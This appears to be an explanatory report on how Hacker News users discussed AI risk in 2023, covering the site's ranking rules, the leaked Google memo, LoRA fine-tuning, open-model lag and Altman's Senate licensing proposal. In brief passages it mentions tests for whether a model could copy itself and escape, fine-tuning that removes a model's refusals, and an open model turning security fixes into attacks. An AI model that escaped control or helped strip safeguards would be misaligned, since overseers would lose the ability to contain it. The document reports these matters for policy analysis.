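# Hacker News on AI risk, April to June 2023: Hinton's departure, the "No Moat" memo, Altman's testimony and the extinction statement

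## How Hacker News works and what it was discussing in spring 2023

Hacker News is a discussion site for programmers and startup founders. Y Combinator, a California company that invests in young startups, runs it. Users submit links or questions, vote on them and comment underneath. A submission and its comments form a thread, and a submission's votes are called points.

In May 2023 the site's users argued over four events in the public debate about artificial intelligence (AI). Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google to speak about the technology's dangers. A leaked Google memo said that freely available models were quickly closing the gap with those of Google and OpenAI. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, asked the US Senate to license powerful AI systems. At the end of the month more than 350 researchers, executives and other professionals signed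 a one-sentence warning about human extinction from AI. Users disagreed about whether anyone could still contain capable models, whether licences would protect the public or the leading companies, and how much weight to give experts' warnings.

Paul Graham, a founder of Y Combinator, launched the site in 2007 as a side project, and its first users were readers of his essays. *The Hacker News tarpit* (Westenberg, 2026) describes them as programmers and founders who liked long essays about programming and startup strategy, most of them already close to Y Combinator. Westenberg puts the present audience at several hundred thousand programmers, though this is a rough figure. In 2023 many of these people were building products on AI models or thinking about it, so for some of them a proposal to license AI development meant licensing their own work.

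Altman, who asked senators for a licensing agency, was president of Y Combinator from 2014 until 2019, then left to lead OpenAI full time. Y Combinator owns Hacker News and pays its moderators, and plenty of regulars would have known that he once ran it.

### From submission to front page

A new submission starts with a single point and competes for one of the thirty places on the front page. Readers can vote a story up but not down. Hacker News gives the principle in its FAQ: the software divides a story's points by a power of the time since someone submitted it. *How ranking works* (2013) gives a full formula:

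$$\text{score} = \frac{(\text{votes} - 1)^{0.8}}{(\text{age in hours} + 2)^{1.8}} \times \text{penalties}$$

The exponent on the votes is below one, so each vote adds a little less than the one before, and doubling the votes raises the score by about 74 percent. The exponent on the age is well above one, so age eventually outweighs any number of votes. The two hours added to the age keep a few friends' votes from pushing a story to the top in its first minutes.

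For a two-hour-old story with 101 votes, the top of the fraction is 100 to the power 0.8, or about 39.8, and the bottom is 4 to the power 1.8, or about 12.1, so the score is about 3.3. For a ten-hour-old story with 401 votes, the top is about 120.7 and the bottom about 87.6, so the score is about 1.4. The younger story ranks higher with about a quarter of the votes, and the older one would need roughly 1,185 votes to match its score.

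Penalties multiply the result, so a single one can reverse that order. The published code in *Inside the news.yc ranking formula* (2009) includes a factor of 0.4 for submissions without a web address. Applying that factor to the younger story lowers its score to about 1.3, just below the older one's. Both accounts of the formula predate the 2023 threads by a decade or more, and according to the earlier one, the live site may differ from the published code, so these numbers are only a rough guide to how the ranking works.

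Some penalties come from users, who can flag a story as not belonging on the site if they have more than 30 karma, which is roughly the upvotes on their own posts minus the downvotes. Daniel Gackle, who has moderated Hacker News since about 2014 under the username dang, explained in a comment that flags push a story down the page. If a story gets enough flags, the software kills it, which closes it to new comments and hides it from everyone except users who have chosen to see dead posts. According to Y Combinator's *An Update on Hacker News*, moderators review flagged items and take flagging privileges away from people who misuse them.

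Another penalty matters more for a subject like AI risk. The software automatically demotes discussions that look overheated. In 2013, according to *How ranking works*, the trigger was at least 40 comments and more comments than votes. In *Tell HN*, a thread about the detector, one user defended this crude measure as trivial to compute and good enough, but somewhat weakened the case by citing a discussion of bathrooms in houses that had drawn over 200 comments and fewer than 100 upvotes. When the detector caught one harmless thread, dang wrote that moderators review the submissions it affects and switch it off for those that are not flame wars.

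Moderators also act directly. They told DeVault (*Analyzing HN moderation & censorship*, 2017) that they lower the rank of posts that are "unsubstantive, baity or sensational", bury duplicates, kill spam, and delete a post only when its author asks. A lowered post usually stays on the front page, further down, and readers can't tell that moderators lowered it.

All of these can affect one story at once. *How Hacker News stays interesting* (Fisher, 2019) describes what happened to Fisher's earlier post about a family history of conspiracy theories, including parents who believe the Earth is flat. The post was at the top of the site for about an hour, then suddenly fell to 26th. Fisher first suspected a conspiracy. The moderators replied that one of them had penalized the post, that the overheated-discussion detector had then kicked in, and that users had flagged it. Fisher came to think this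 was a good thing, and for the front page it may well be, but it meant that the post's rank was not a reliable measure of interest in it.

A story's success also depends heavily on luck. Higher-ranked stories get more readers and therefore more votes, which raise their rank further, so a story that gets few early votes may never catch up. Quality News, a project that tries to correct for this effect, points to a story that got 6 upvotes across its first two submissions and 437 on its third. Hacker News partly addresses the problem by giving some overlooked submissions another try at the front page. Ecosyste.ms' *A List of Hacker News's Undocumented Features and Behaviors* lists this feature as the "second-chance pool".

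### What a top comment is evidence of

Comments on Hacker News rank by the same rule as stories, so the top comment in a thread is the one most favoured, relative to its age, by the people who opened the thread and voted. Users with enough karma can also downvote comments. The site shows a comment's score only to the person who wrote it, so later readers can see the order of the comments but not whether the first beat the second by three votes or three hundred. People who quote Hacker News usually quote the top comment and tend to present it as what "Hacker News thinks", which is a much stronger claim than the ranking supports.

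Most readers do not vote at all. The thread on the release of GPT-4, one of the largest that spring, reached 4,091 points, or roughly one vote per hundred readers in an audience of several hundred thousand. Individual comments presumably get far fewer votes. Commenters and voters are also only partly the same people. Below dang's remark about the detector, one user objected to comparing comments with upvotes at all, saying they commented often and very rarely upvoted. In the bathroom thread, only about half of the 144 commenters had upvoted the story.

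Negative posts also tend to do better on the site. *65% of Hacker News Posts Have Negative Sentiment, and They Outperform*, by Dubach, bases this finding on a language model that classifies text as positive or negative. "Negative" here mostly means criticism of technology, doubt about announcements and complaints about industry practice, and Dubach regards most of it as substantive. The analysis leaves open whether negativity attracts votes or contested subjects attract both negativity and votes. Either way, a sceptical comment at the top of a thread about an AI company's proposal is close to what one would expect on this site, whatever the merits of the proposal. A highly voted comment in the company's defence would be more informative.

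The same thread can also look hostile in its first hour and moderate by the evening, even when hardly anyone has changed their mind. The first comments under a provocative link tend to be objections, because these are quick to feel and type. Later readers think the objections unfair and write longer replies defending the article, and these replies often end up with more votes.

The threads are a poor guide to how common each opinion was, but they show which arguments were circulating among programmers, and commenters sometimes made an argument better than the press did.

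### The months before May

OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022, and by the following spring AI took up a large share of the site. The GPT-4 thread of 14 March 2023 drew 4,091 points and 2,507 comments, according to Plushcap's *OpenAI on HN*, and a thread on ChatGPT plugins nine days later drew 1,875 points and 1,106 comments. For comparison, most of the daily number-one stories in *Hacker News Headlines* (bodaso, 2021) have between 500 and 2,000 points.

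Open-weight models were also spreading over the same weeks. These are models whose weights, the numbers learned in training, anyone can download and use to run the model. In 2023 nearly everybody called them "open source". In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of LLaMA, its family of language models, to researchers who applied for them. In early March someone posted the weights online for anyone to download. By 10 March a programmer had published llama.cpp, software that ran LLaMA on an ordinary Apple laptop, and Plushcap records 989 points for the thread about it.

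In March the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. The letter cited "profound risks to society and humanity", and its signers included more than 1,000 researchers and technology leaders, according to Goudarzi (2023) in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. It brought the idea of a deliberate slowdown to a general audience six weeks before Hinton resigned. However, a pause would bind only the laboratories that agreed to it, and the leaked LLaMA model was already on thousands of hard drives.

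### The four events of May

Hinton's departure became public on Monday 1 May. He said on Twitter that he left so that he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering the effect on Google, according to DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023).

Three days later the research newsletter SemiAnalysis published the leaked memo. SemiAnalysis attributed it to a researcher at Google, but it had come from an anonymous person who shared it on a public Discord server. Willison (2023), in *Leaked Google document*, thought it looked real and added that the analysis would stand even if it were not. The memo's central term, "moat", is investors' slang for a lasting advantage that keeps competitors from taking a company's business. Its argument depends on fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples to change what it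 does, and in particular on low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. LoRA leaves the original weights unchanged and trains two small matrices alongside them, which makes fine-tuning cheap enough for a hobbyist.

Altman appeared before a Senate panel on 16 May. Bartz and Dastin reported in *OpenAI chief goes before US Congress to propose licenses for building AI* that, according to the written testimony, he would advocate licensing or registration for AI with certain capabilities. Licensing would require developers to get the government's permission to build or release certain models. The usual worry about such rules is regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the firms it regulates instead of the public.

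On 30 May the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) presented the one-sentence statement on extinction risk from AI, the possibility that advanced AI causes the death of all humans. The statement's signers included Hinton, Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind.

The thread titles below come from two of the several Hacker News digests that people kept at the time, Hacker News Recap's *Google's AI Vulnerability* (2023) and HN AI Newsletter's *Last Week's AI Highlights from HN #5*.

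| Date (2023) | Event | Document under discussion | Thread title | Title recorded in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 May | Hinton leaves Google | Hinton's public explanation | Not in either digest | – |
| 4 May | Google memo leaks | The memo, as SemiAnalysis published it | Google "We have no moat, and neither does OpenAI" | Hacker News Recap |
| 16 May | Altman testifies in the Senate | Reuters report by Bartz and Dastin | Sam Altman goes before US Congress to propose licenses for building AI | HN AI Newsletter |
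| 30 May | Extinction statement | The Center for AI Safety's sentence | Not in either digest | – |

Neither digest gives points or comment counts, and neither reproduces a comment. Hacker News Recap, a podcast with AI-generated text and audio, puts the memo first among ten top posts of 4 May. HN AI Newsletter adds a short summary to the Altman link, but it summarizes the Reuters article and not the discussion on the site. The digests therefore show that two of the threads existed and what they linked to, but not what the commenters argued. Neither digest lists a thread title for Hinton's departure or the extinction statement.

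They do show that the arguments were scattered across submissions. HackerNews Digest Daily's *Hacker News Top Stories with Summaries (May 04, 2023)* (2023) led with a separate submission about the memo, which linked to Willison's post. There were more submissions about the hearing. Besides the Reuters link, HN AI Newsletter lists reports of the same news from the *Wall Street Journal* and a Qatari paper, *The Peninsula*, and a story about a senator who had used ChatGPT to write opening remarks. It also lists a letter to the Senate in which the company Stability AI argued for open models, and a Bloomberg opinion piece that called Altman the wrong person to ask about regulation. Any of these submissions could have had its own top comment, chosen by different voters.

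The same issue of the newsletter also gives some idea of what these readers were doing when they were not arguing about policy. One of its roughly fifty links explained how to run a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model on a graphics card with 6 gigabytes of memory. Another offered a complete pipeline for training an open model from scratch.

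## The leaked Google memo and whether AI models could be contained

Patel and Ahmad (2023) published the memo on SemiAnalysis in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*. They wrote that they had verified it, but that it gave only one Google employee's opinion and they disagreed with it. Bloomberg named the employee the next day. According to Love, Metz and Alba (2023), in *‘We have no secret sauce’*, Luke Sernau, a senior software engineer, had posted the document on an internal Google system in early April, and colleagues had since shared it thousands of times. The leaked version's timeline runs to 15 April, so Sernau either posted it a little later than reported or kept adding to it.

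Some readers thought Sernau was not qualified to make the argument. One chief executive complained to the host of Latent Space's *No Moat*, a podcast episode about the leak, that Sernau did not seem to work in the AI parts of Google and that software engineers don't understand moats. These objections matter less because most of the memo's argument relies on models that people outside Google had released that spring, which readers could try for themselves.

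The memo and Willison's commentary on it each had a thread on Hacker News. Zemlin (2025), in *We Have No Moat*, a post for the Linux Foundation, recalled "thousands of comments" there. That is probably too high for one thread, since even the GPT-4 thread in March drew about 2,500.

### Sernau's argument

LLaMA leaked in early March. Meta had trained the model in four sizes, from 7 to 65 billion parameters, but had not taught it to follow instructions or hold a conversation. Outsiders did both within four weeks of the leak. On 13 March Stanford released Alpaca, a version of LLaMA that followed instructions, and the programmer Eric Wang published code that did the same training within hours on a single RTX 4090, a graphics card for video games. Then several universities released Vicuna, a 13-billion-parameter model. They had fine-tuned LLaMA on ChatGPT conversations that users had posted on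 a sharing site, and the training cost $300. Sernau dated Vicuna to 19 March, but the announcement that the memo links to is dated 30 March.

Sernau's best-known comparison set $100 and 13 billion parameters on the open side against $10 million and 540 billion parameters at Google. This overstates Google's disadvantage, because the $100 covered only the fine-tuning of LLaMA, which Meta had already paid to train. A fair comparison would add Meta's training costs to the open side.

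The rest of the argument is mostly about speed. Sernau thought that if almost anyone can improve a small model in a day for about $100, and others can build on the result, the improvements would soon outweigh the head start of a much larger model. Retraining a giant model from scratch throws away whatever people have added to the old one. Sernau thought image generation had already followed this pattern, with the openly released Stable Diffusion attracting marketplaces, interfaces and product integrations that OpenAI's closed DALL-E never got.

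Sernau concluded that customers would not pay for a restricted model when a free, unrestricted one was about as good, and that Google should therefore publish the weights of some small models and try to become the platform others build on, as it had with Chrome and Android. Company policy was nearly the opposite. The Decoder's *Someone at Google thinks open-source AI is winning the race* cites a *Washington Post* report that Google's AI chief, Jeff Dean, had told researchers in February to share their work only once it was part of a product.

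### How LoRA makes retraining cheap

Sernau thought Google was underusing LoRA, which was behind much of this work. A language model consists largely of matrices, which are big grids of numbers, and ordinary fine-tuning adjusts every number in them. LoRA instead corrects a matrix *W* by adding the product of its two small ones, *B* and *A*:

$$W' = W + BA$$

If *W* is a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, it has 16,777,216 entries. For a correction of rank 8, *B* is 4,096 by 8 and *A* is 8 by 4,096. Together they have 65,536 entries, about 0.4 percent as many as *W*. Their product is the same size as *W*, so the correction can change every entry of *W*, but only in patterns that the 8 columns of *B* and the 8 rows of *A* can produce.

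For a square matrix with *d* rows and a correction of rank *r*, the saving is a factor of *d*/(2*r*), here 256. Sernau wrote of a factor of up to several thousand, and leaving most matrices uncorrected can bring the saving near that. For example, the smallest LLaMA has 32 layers and about 6.7 billion parameters. A rank-8 correction to two matrices in each layer trains about 4.2 million numbers, or one for every 1,600 in the model. Training software usually keeps several extra values in memory for every number it adjusts, so adjusting fewer numbers saves memory, which is a large part of why the method fits on a gaming card.

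The finished correction is about 8 megabytes, so people can share it without the model. Sernau also thought that anyone could legally share a LoRA file, because Meta's licence covered the LLaMA weights and the file does not contain them.

Corrections trained separately, such as one for dialogue and another for reasoning, can also be added together, and Sernau pointed out that the sum need not be low-rank even though each part is. This is mathematically correct, since 512 corrections of rank 8 could together reach the full rank of 4,096. But the sum may not make a better model, because the corrections come from different data and can interfere with each other. A correction also fits only the exact version of the model it was trained on. On the podcast, Willison thought this supported the memo, since an old open model with years of corrections stacked on it might beat a new one that has none.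 Sernau expected the same, but had only a few weeks of results as evidence.

### Whether the small models were nearly as good

Sernau wrote that the best open models were already "largely indistinguishable from ChatGPT". The chart in the memo came from Vicuna's makers, who used GPT-4 to grade several models' answers. With ChatGPT at 100 percent, LLaMA-13B scored 68, Alpaca 76, Vicuna 92 and Google's chatbot Bard 93. Sernau called this method "suspect" but thought Vicuna was clearly better than the models before it.

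The human comparisons were not much stronger evidence. Sernau cited Koala, a 13-billion-parameter model from Berkeley, under a heading that said people couldn't tell the difference between it and ChatGPT. Users preferred Koala or had no preference more than half the time. Because that figure includes ties, users could have preferred ChatGPT nearly half the time and Koala much less often.

Arithmetic was an easy way to tell the models apart. In the comments on LWN's *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI" (SemiAnalysis)* (2023), a post on a Linux news site, one reader asked several of the models mentioned in the memo to calculate 3×4×5. Koala answered 3,000, and a model from the Open Assistant project, which Sernau had described as close to ChatGPT in human preference, answered 20. Even Willison, who found the memo convincing, said on the podcast that no open model was quite as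 good as GPT-3.5, the model behind the free ChatGPT.

Three weeks after the leak, a Berkeley group that included Koala's developers published a much more careful test. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on 0.3 million to 150 million tokens (word fragments) of ChatGPT's output. Crowd workers rated about 70 percent of the imitation models' answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. But on standard tests of knowledge and skill, the imitation models closed little or none of the gap between the base model and ChatGPT, except on tasks that the training data covered heavily. On a test of factual questions, more imitation data made the models slightly worse, while a larger base model helped.

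The researchers explained that the models had learned ChatGPT's style. They wrote confident, well-organised answers, and raters who did not check the facts gave them credit for it. The study explains why Vicuna and Koala did well in the comparisons Sernau cited and undercuts the claim those comparisons were meant to support. It does not show that open models had to stay behind. The researchers thought better base models would close the gap, which is roughly what happened.

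### A lead or a moat

Hacker News users disputed the quality claim too. Some time after the memo, behnamoh posted a question to the site titled *OpenAI does have a moat. Why do people think it doesn't?* (copied on a mirror). The user complained that no other model, open or closed, came close to GPT-4. Open models were at best near GPT-3, the user wrote, and OpenAI did seem to have a "secret sauce", which Sernau had denied.

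Another user, crazygringo, replied that a better product is not a moat, meaning that OpenAI could have the best model by a wide margin and still have nothing to stop a competitor from matching it the next year. This seems right, so the memo's two claims need to be tested separately. Sernau could be wrong that open models had nearly caught up in May 2023 but right that no company could keep its lead.

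Critics elsewhere argued that the moat was something other than the model. Interconnects' *Unfortunately, OpenAI and Google have moats* argued that most people would stay with Google out of habit even if Bing were twice as good, and that ChatGPT was becoming the default in the same way. Alessio Fanelli, a host of the Latent Space podcast, thought the advantage would come from having enough graphics processors to serve a model to millions of users, even if the best model was free.

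### Copying a model and training one

Sernau's memo was about business, but it also matters for risk. He wrote that outsiders had "obviated" the problem of releasing models responsibly rather than solved it, and that the control Google and OpenAI thought they had was "a fiction". Nobody can take back a file that thousands of people have downloaded. The cheap retraining that teaches a model to hold a conversation can also teach it to answer requests that its developer trained it to refuse. Prosecuting individuals is impractical. Someone who wants to misuse a model can therefore pick a free one and avoid any limits placed on a few companies. If this is correct, Hinton's worry about bad actors is much harder to answer.

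In *Much ado about censored*, another LWN comment, ekj (2023) distinguished two reasons for holding a model back, which were to prevent runaway self-improvement and to keep a company out of controversy. ekj welcomed open models as a way around the second kind of restriction, because users could switch to them if companies restricted their own models too much. But once people can download a model, a company can't hold it back for either reason.

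The argument holds for models that are already public. It is weaker for the next, stronger model, because someone has to train that model first, and LoRA helps little with that. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimates that the Chinese company Moonshot used 5.8 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model released in January 2026. A single RTX 4090, the card used to retrain LLaMA within hours, would take more than 1,800 years to do this, even at a generous 10¹⁴ operations per second. In Sernau's own timeline, individuals and university groups did the fine-tuning, but the base models came from Meta and from Cerebras, a chip company.

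So control is possible when an organisation with thousands of processors decides whether to publish its model's weights. A government could restrict that decision, by licensing or otherwise, but only for companies within its reach, and the strongest open-weight models now come from China. The computation needed to reach a given level of ability also falls over time. Epoch estimates that Kimi K2.5 took a little over a quarter of the computation used to train GPT-4, yet it scores 148 on Epoch's capability index, compared with 126 for the original GPT-4. A restriction based on training computation would have to tighten every year to keep the same abilities out of circulation.

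### The gap since 2023

SemiAnalysis itself later measured how far off the memo had been. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) ran old and new models on tests from each period and scored them relative to the period's best. Llama 2, which Meta released in the summer of 2023, scored 39.9, and GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 75.7. No open model passed GPT-3.5 Turbo's score until July 2024, more than a year after Sernau had called open models nearly indistinguishable from ChatGPT. The first to pass it, Llama 3.1, had 405 billion parameters, about thirty times as many as Vicuna, which is hard to reconcile with Sernau's view that giant models were a handicap.

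After that, open models caught up faster. OpenAI's first reasoning model appeared in September 2024, and an open model matched it in 8.5 months. Open models took 4.8 to 6 months to match the first closed models of the current period, which work as agents. But these figures measure the time to match the first closed models of each period, and by then the closed companies had usually released something better.

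Other measurements compare open models with the best closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, finds when a publicly available closed model first reached an open model's score. Mozilla's *The state of open source AI* (2026) compares the length of the tasks models can complete. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 benchmarks and separates those with public questions from those with private ones. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* looks only at cybersecurity.

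| Source | What it measures | Open-weight lag |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Best open model, 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
| Raschka | Best US open model, same day | 177 days |
| Epoch AI | General index, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks | about 4.4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8–10 months |
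| Barry | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months |

The private benchmarks probably measure the gap better, because developers can train on tasks that closely resemble public tests. Raschka's method may also understate the gap, since companies can have stronger models they haven't released. It isn't clear that the gap is still shrinking. By this method, Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind when it came out, DeepSeek-R1 130 days, and Kimi K3.1 Pro, the current open leader, 64 days.

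Open models have not overtaken closed ones, despite Sernau's prediction, but no closed company has stayed far ahead of them for long. People do pay for restricted models. Cloutier and colleagues report that Anthropic has added more than $65 billion in annual recurring revenue since May 2025. They prefer its Fable 5 to Kimi K3 for daily work, although Kimi K3 scores higher on their tests. Open models also have a large market. Fireworks, a US company that runs them for customers, processes over 40 trillion tokens a day, twice the volume of OpenAI's paid interface at the end of March. Its catalogue includes Chinese models such as Kimi and DeepSeek, so US businesses can use these without sending data to China.

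Hacker News users were still arguing about the memo in late 2025. When one asked how AI companies would make money if open models were competitive, teleforce linked to the 2023 thread and answered that a company can profit from running a model it doesn't own, as Amazon does with databases. Tepix doubted that the margins would be good, because customers can easily switch hosts. Another user objected that the Google quotation was two and a half years old. KeplerBoy also cringed at its age, but thought that everything since had proved it right, and would still happily have used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, by then an old model.

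For someone worried about misuse, the problem is that an old model can still be good enough to do harm. A company that keeps its model closed can refuse requests, watch for abuse and cut off customers. At the current lags between closed and open models, these controls keep a new ability out of general circulation for somewhere between three and ten months. Defenders can use that time to fix software if they know what is coming, but attackers can use the fixes to work out how to attack software that hasn't been updated. In October 2026 Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* listed a report in which GLM-5.3, the leading open model on cybersecurity, turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received the update, at roughly $1,000 each.

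## Altman's licensing proposal and the charge of regulatory capture

Altman testified to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on 16 May 2023, twelve days after the memo leaked. He proposed licensing the training and release of powerful new models, which a government might still be able to control.

### What Altman asked for

Altman (2023), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, asked the government to consider "licensing or registration requirements" for developing and releasing models above "a crucial threshold of capabilities". Companies would have their models tested before release, partly by outsiders, and publish the results. A wide range of experts and organisations would write and update the safety standards, and governments would work out how to license AI internationally. The written testimony did not mention a new agency.

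According to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Oversight of AI* (2023), Senator Lindsey Graham pointed out that nobody can build a nuclear power plant without a licence from a commission, and asked whether AI should work the same way. Altman said OpenAI would be enthusiastic about that. When Senator John Kennedy asked the witnesses what they would do if they were in charge, Altman proposed an agency that grants licences above a certain level of capability and can revoke them, safety tests that a model must pass before release, and audits by independent experts. One test would check whether a model could copy itself and escape onto other computers.

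Nearly everything in this plan depends on the licensing threshold, and Altman was not consistent about it. He told Senator Jon Ossoff that the easiest measure was the amount of computation that goes into a model, with a limit that "could go up or down" as algorithms became more efficient. He preferred a threshold based on what a model can do, such as the ability to help create new biological agents or to influence people's behaviour and beliefs. Including influence might have covered models already in use, since another witness had just cited a study in which opinionated language models changed users' views. But Altman also told Senator Mazie Hirono that he wanted licences for systems approaching artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, and "not for what these models are capable of today".

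Altman told Ossoff that a new law should not stop the work of small companies, researchers and open-source developers, though they might still need some rules. Fortune (2023), in a September article on the investor Bill Gurley's warnings about regulatory capture, quotes him more bluntly from the same hearing as saying, "We still need them to comply with things." Pirate Wires (2023) reported on the day of the hearing that the licences would ideally apply to companies like Google and OpenAI and not to smaller open-source models.

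### What Marcus and Montgomery wanted instead

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, also favoured licensing but trusted the companies much less. "We have to stop letting them set all the rules," he wrote in his testimony. He wanted a safety review like the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA's), involving independent scientists, before a company releases a product to something like 100 million people. He also wanted an agency that could recall products after release, and public money for research on making AI trustworthy. Later in the hearing he warned about regulatory capture, describing rules that keep small companies out without making anyone safer.

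But Marcus gave the hearing's clearest example of a rule that would burden a small developer. He wanted an outside agency to check Auto-GPT for security risks before its release. Auto-GPT was a free program that gave a language model access to the internet and source code, and its developers had released it within weeks of OpenAI announcing ChatGPT plugins.

Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, did not want a new agency. She asked Congress to regulate the uses of AI rather than the technology itself. Under this "precision regulation", a company that used AI in decisions about credit or jobs would have to assess the effects and test for bias, while a chatbot that recommended restaurants would face few rules. Existing regulators would do most of the enforcement. Senator Hirono objected that people can ask the same model for a joke or for help with election fraud, so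 a rule about uses doesn't settle what to do about the model.

Montgomery's plan also suited IBM, which sold AI to businesses rather than consumers and had already developed tools for documenting and monitoring models. If self-interest counts against Altman's proposal, it should also count against Montgomery's.

### The threads

The main Hacker News thread linked to the Reuters story by Bartz and Dastin, which began as a preview based on the written testimony. That testimony contained the threshold but nothing about startups or open-source developers. The first commenters may therefore have been judging a licensing plan without the exemptions that Altman described a few hours later.

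The week's submissions in HN AI Newsletter also include a site explaining the European Union's AI Act and a CNBC story about Altman attending the Bilderberg meeting, a private annual conference of politicians and executives. The CNBC story probably didn't reassure anyone who already suspected an inside deal.

Among the other submissions, Stability AI's letter to the Senate came closest to an industry counterproposal. The company, which had released Stable Diffusion, argued that outsiders can inspect open models and that open models help competition. It also had a commercial stake, because a licensing agency could have refused to approve its models for release.

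Hacker News users who called AI rules regulatory capture also asked whether downloading a model's weights would become illegal. They doubted that developers in other countries would follow American rules.

### How licensing could protect the leaders

Techdirt's *Sam Altman Wants The Government To Build Him A Moat* connected the hearing to the Google memo. If OpenAI had no lasting advantage over open-source competitors, a licence could give it one. The economist George Stigler had argued more generally in 1971 that industries usually acquire regulation for their own benefit.

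The argument begins with fixed costs. Suppose a licence costs $10 million a year in tests, audits and lawyers. That is 1 percent of revenue for a company that takes in $1 billion, and 50 percent for a company that takes in $20 million. The first company would hardly notice and the second would probably close. The smaller company is at a disadvantage because the cost is the same for both. If the agency charged 1 percent of revenue instead, the smaller company would pay $200,000 and be no worse off relative to its competitor.

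Waiting for approval makes this worse. If the smaller company spends $1 million a month, a six-month wait costs it another $6 million, while the larger one keeps selling models that already have licences. Gans, an economist, thought the prospect of such delays would also limit what startups could promise investors, so some would never get started. Econlib described OpenAI's temptation to keep up its profits by having the government reduce the number of competitors instead of constantly improving ChatGPT.

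Incumbents can also help write the rules, because regulators need technical knowledge and in 2023 much of it was inside the companies. Altman had dinner with dozens of lawmakers the night before the hearing, according to Fortune (2023), and the subcommittee's chairman, Richard Blumenthal, thanked him and Montgomery for meeting senators privately to help guide their work. Altman promised to send Kennedy details of the tests he had in mind. When Kennedy asked who would be qualified to run the system, Altman offered to recommend people.

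None of this is improper, since senators who want to regulate a new technology have to ask someone who understands it. But a company will tend to suggest tests it already knows how to run. The test for self-copying is an example, since OpenAI had already arranged for an outside group to evaluate whether GPT-4 could carry out certain autonomous actions.

Finally, a threshold that starts high can come down. Altman told Ossoff that a limit on computation would have to change. Regulators would have a good safety reason to lower it, since the computation needed for a given ability keeps falling. Each reduction would bring in smaller developers, who would then face the fixed cost. This is the most convincing part of the argument because it doesn't require anyone to act in bad faith.

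### Replies to the charge

OpenAI's leaders repeated the exemption for smaller models the week after the hearing. *OpenAI reveals the anti-regulatory intent of its regulatory disinformation* (Bryson, 2023) quotes their statement that companies and open-source projects should be able to develop models "below a significant capability threshold" without licences or audits. If the threshold is near the level of the best models, only companies that can afford to train such models need a licence. One Hacker News user asked which of the proposed rules would seriously stop anyone from starting an AI company, given that computing power was already the real barrier. To extend the invented example, the licence would add a tenth to the costs of a company that spends $100 million on training, which is unlikely to decide whether it enters the market.

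This is a good reply as long as the threshold stays high, but it is weaker for anyone who wants to publish the weights of a very capable model. A licence that required developers to cut off users who misuse a model could end open releases of the most capable models, even if the licence were free.

A self-interested proposal can still be right. Marcus supported licensing too, and he had no obvious reason to help OpenAI. Altman told Kennedy that he owned no equity in the company, but this proves little, since chief executives have other reasons to want their companies to win. The best evidence of mixed motives came from Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist. Fortune's September article quotes him calling open-sourcing very powerful AI "a bad idea" because people could eventually use it to do great harm. But he added that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side".

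Regulation has also made some industries safer, as even critics of AI regulation accept. Gil, in *AI Regulation*, thought that rules for AI were premature and that the incumbents' calls for them were self-serving, but agreed that the FDA's regulation of food can protect people from disease outbreaks. Graham's example of nuclear plants supports the same point. These cases show that licensing can work, but they don't rule out capture, because a licence that protects the public can also keep competitors out.

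Licences also depend on good tests. A food inspector knows how to look for salmonella, but in 2023 nobody had a reliable way to measure most of the abilities that worried Altman. Understanding AI's *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI* warned that testing AI models for safety would not be easy. A licence based on poor tests would cause all the harms described in the capture argument and bring few of the benefits.

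### What OpenAI did outside the hearing

If Altman wanted regulation to protect OpenAI from competitors, the company should also have welcomed strict rules in the European Union, which was much closer than the United States to passing a binding law. But on 24 May 2023, eight days after the hearing, Altman told reporters in London that OpenAI might stop operating in the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act. Two days later he wrote on Twitter that the company had no plans to leave.

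In June, TIME reported on OpenAI's lobbying over the Act, drawing partly on a white paper the company had sent to EU officials in September 2022. OpenAI had argued that its large general-purpose models should not count as "high-risk", the category with the strictest requirements short of a ban. Some of the changes it wanted reportedly made it into the draft that the European Parliament approved that month.

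In Europe, OpenAI tried to weaken rules that would also have burdened its smaller competitors, which does not fit well with a plan to build a moat out of regulation. It fits better with a different charge, that Altman wanted strict rules only for systems that did not exist yet. The blog Jabberwocking called his proposal "pie in the sky" because it covered only superintelligence, AI well beyond human ability, which it estimated was the better part of twenty years away. Bryson accused Altman both of trying to avoid regulation and of trying to use it to corner the market. A company could want both, but the lobbying over the AI Act is mainly evidence that OpenAI wanted to avoid regulation.

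Jabberwocking's timeline looks wrong in hindsight. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reports that by August 2026, AI executives were sending Washington competing plans for superintelligence and disagreeing over whether it was safer to spread powerful AI or contain it.

In the United States, OpenAI's position changed almost completely. *OpenAI points to China as reason why it should escape copyright rules* (Meyer, 2025) reports that in March 2025 the company cited competition with China as a reason to free it from state AI bills. Two months later Altman told the Senate that requiring government approval to release a model would be "disastrous". Fortune (2025) noted that he hardly mentioned AI safety, unlike in 2023, and now wanted "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down".

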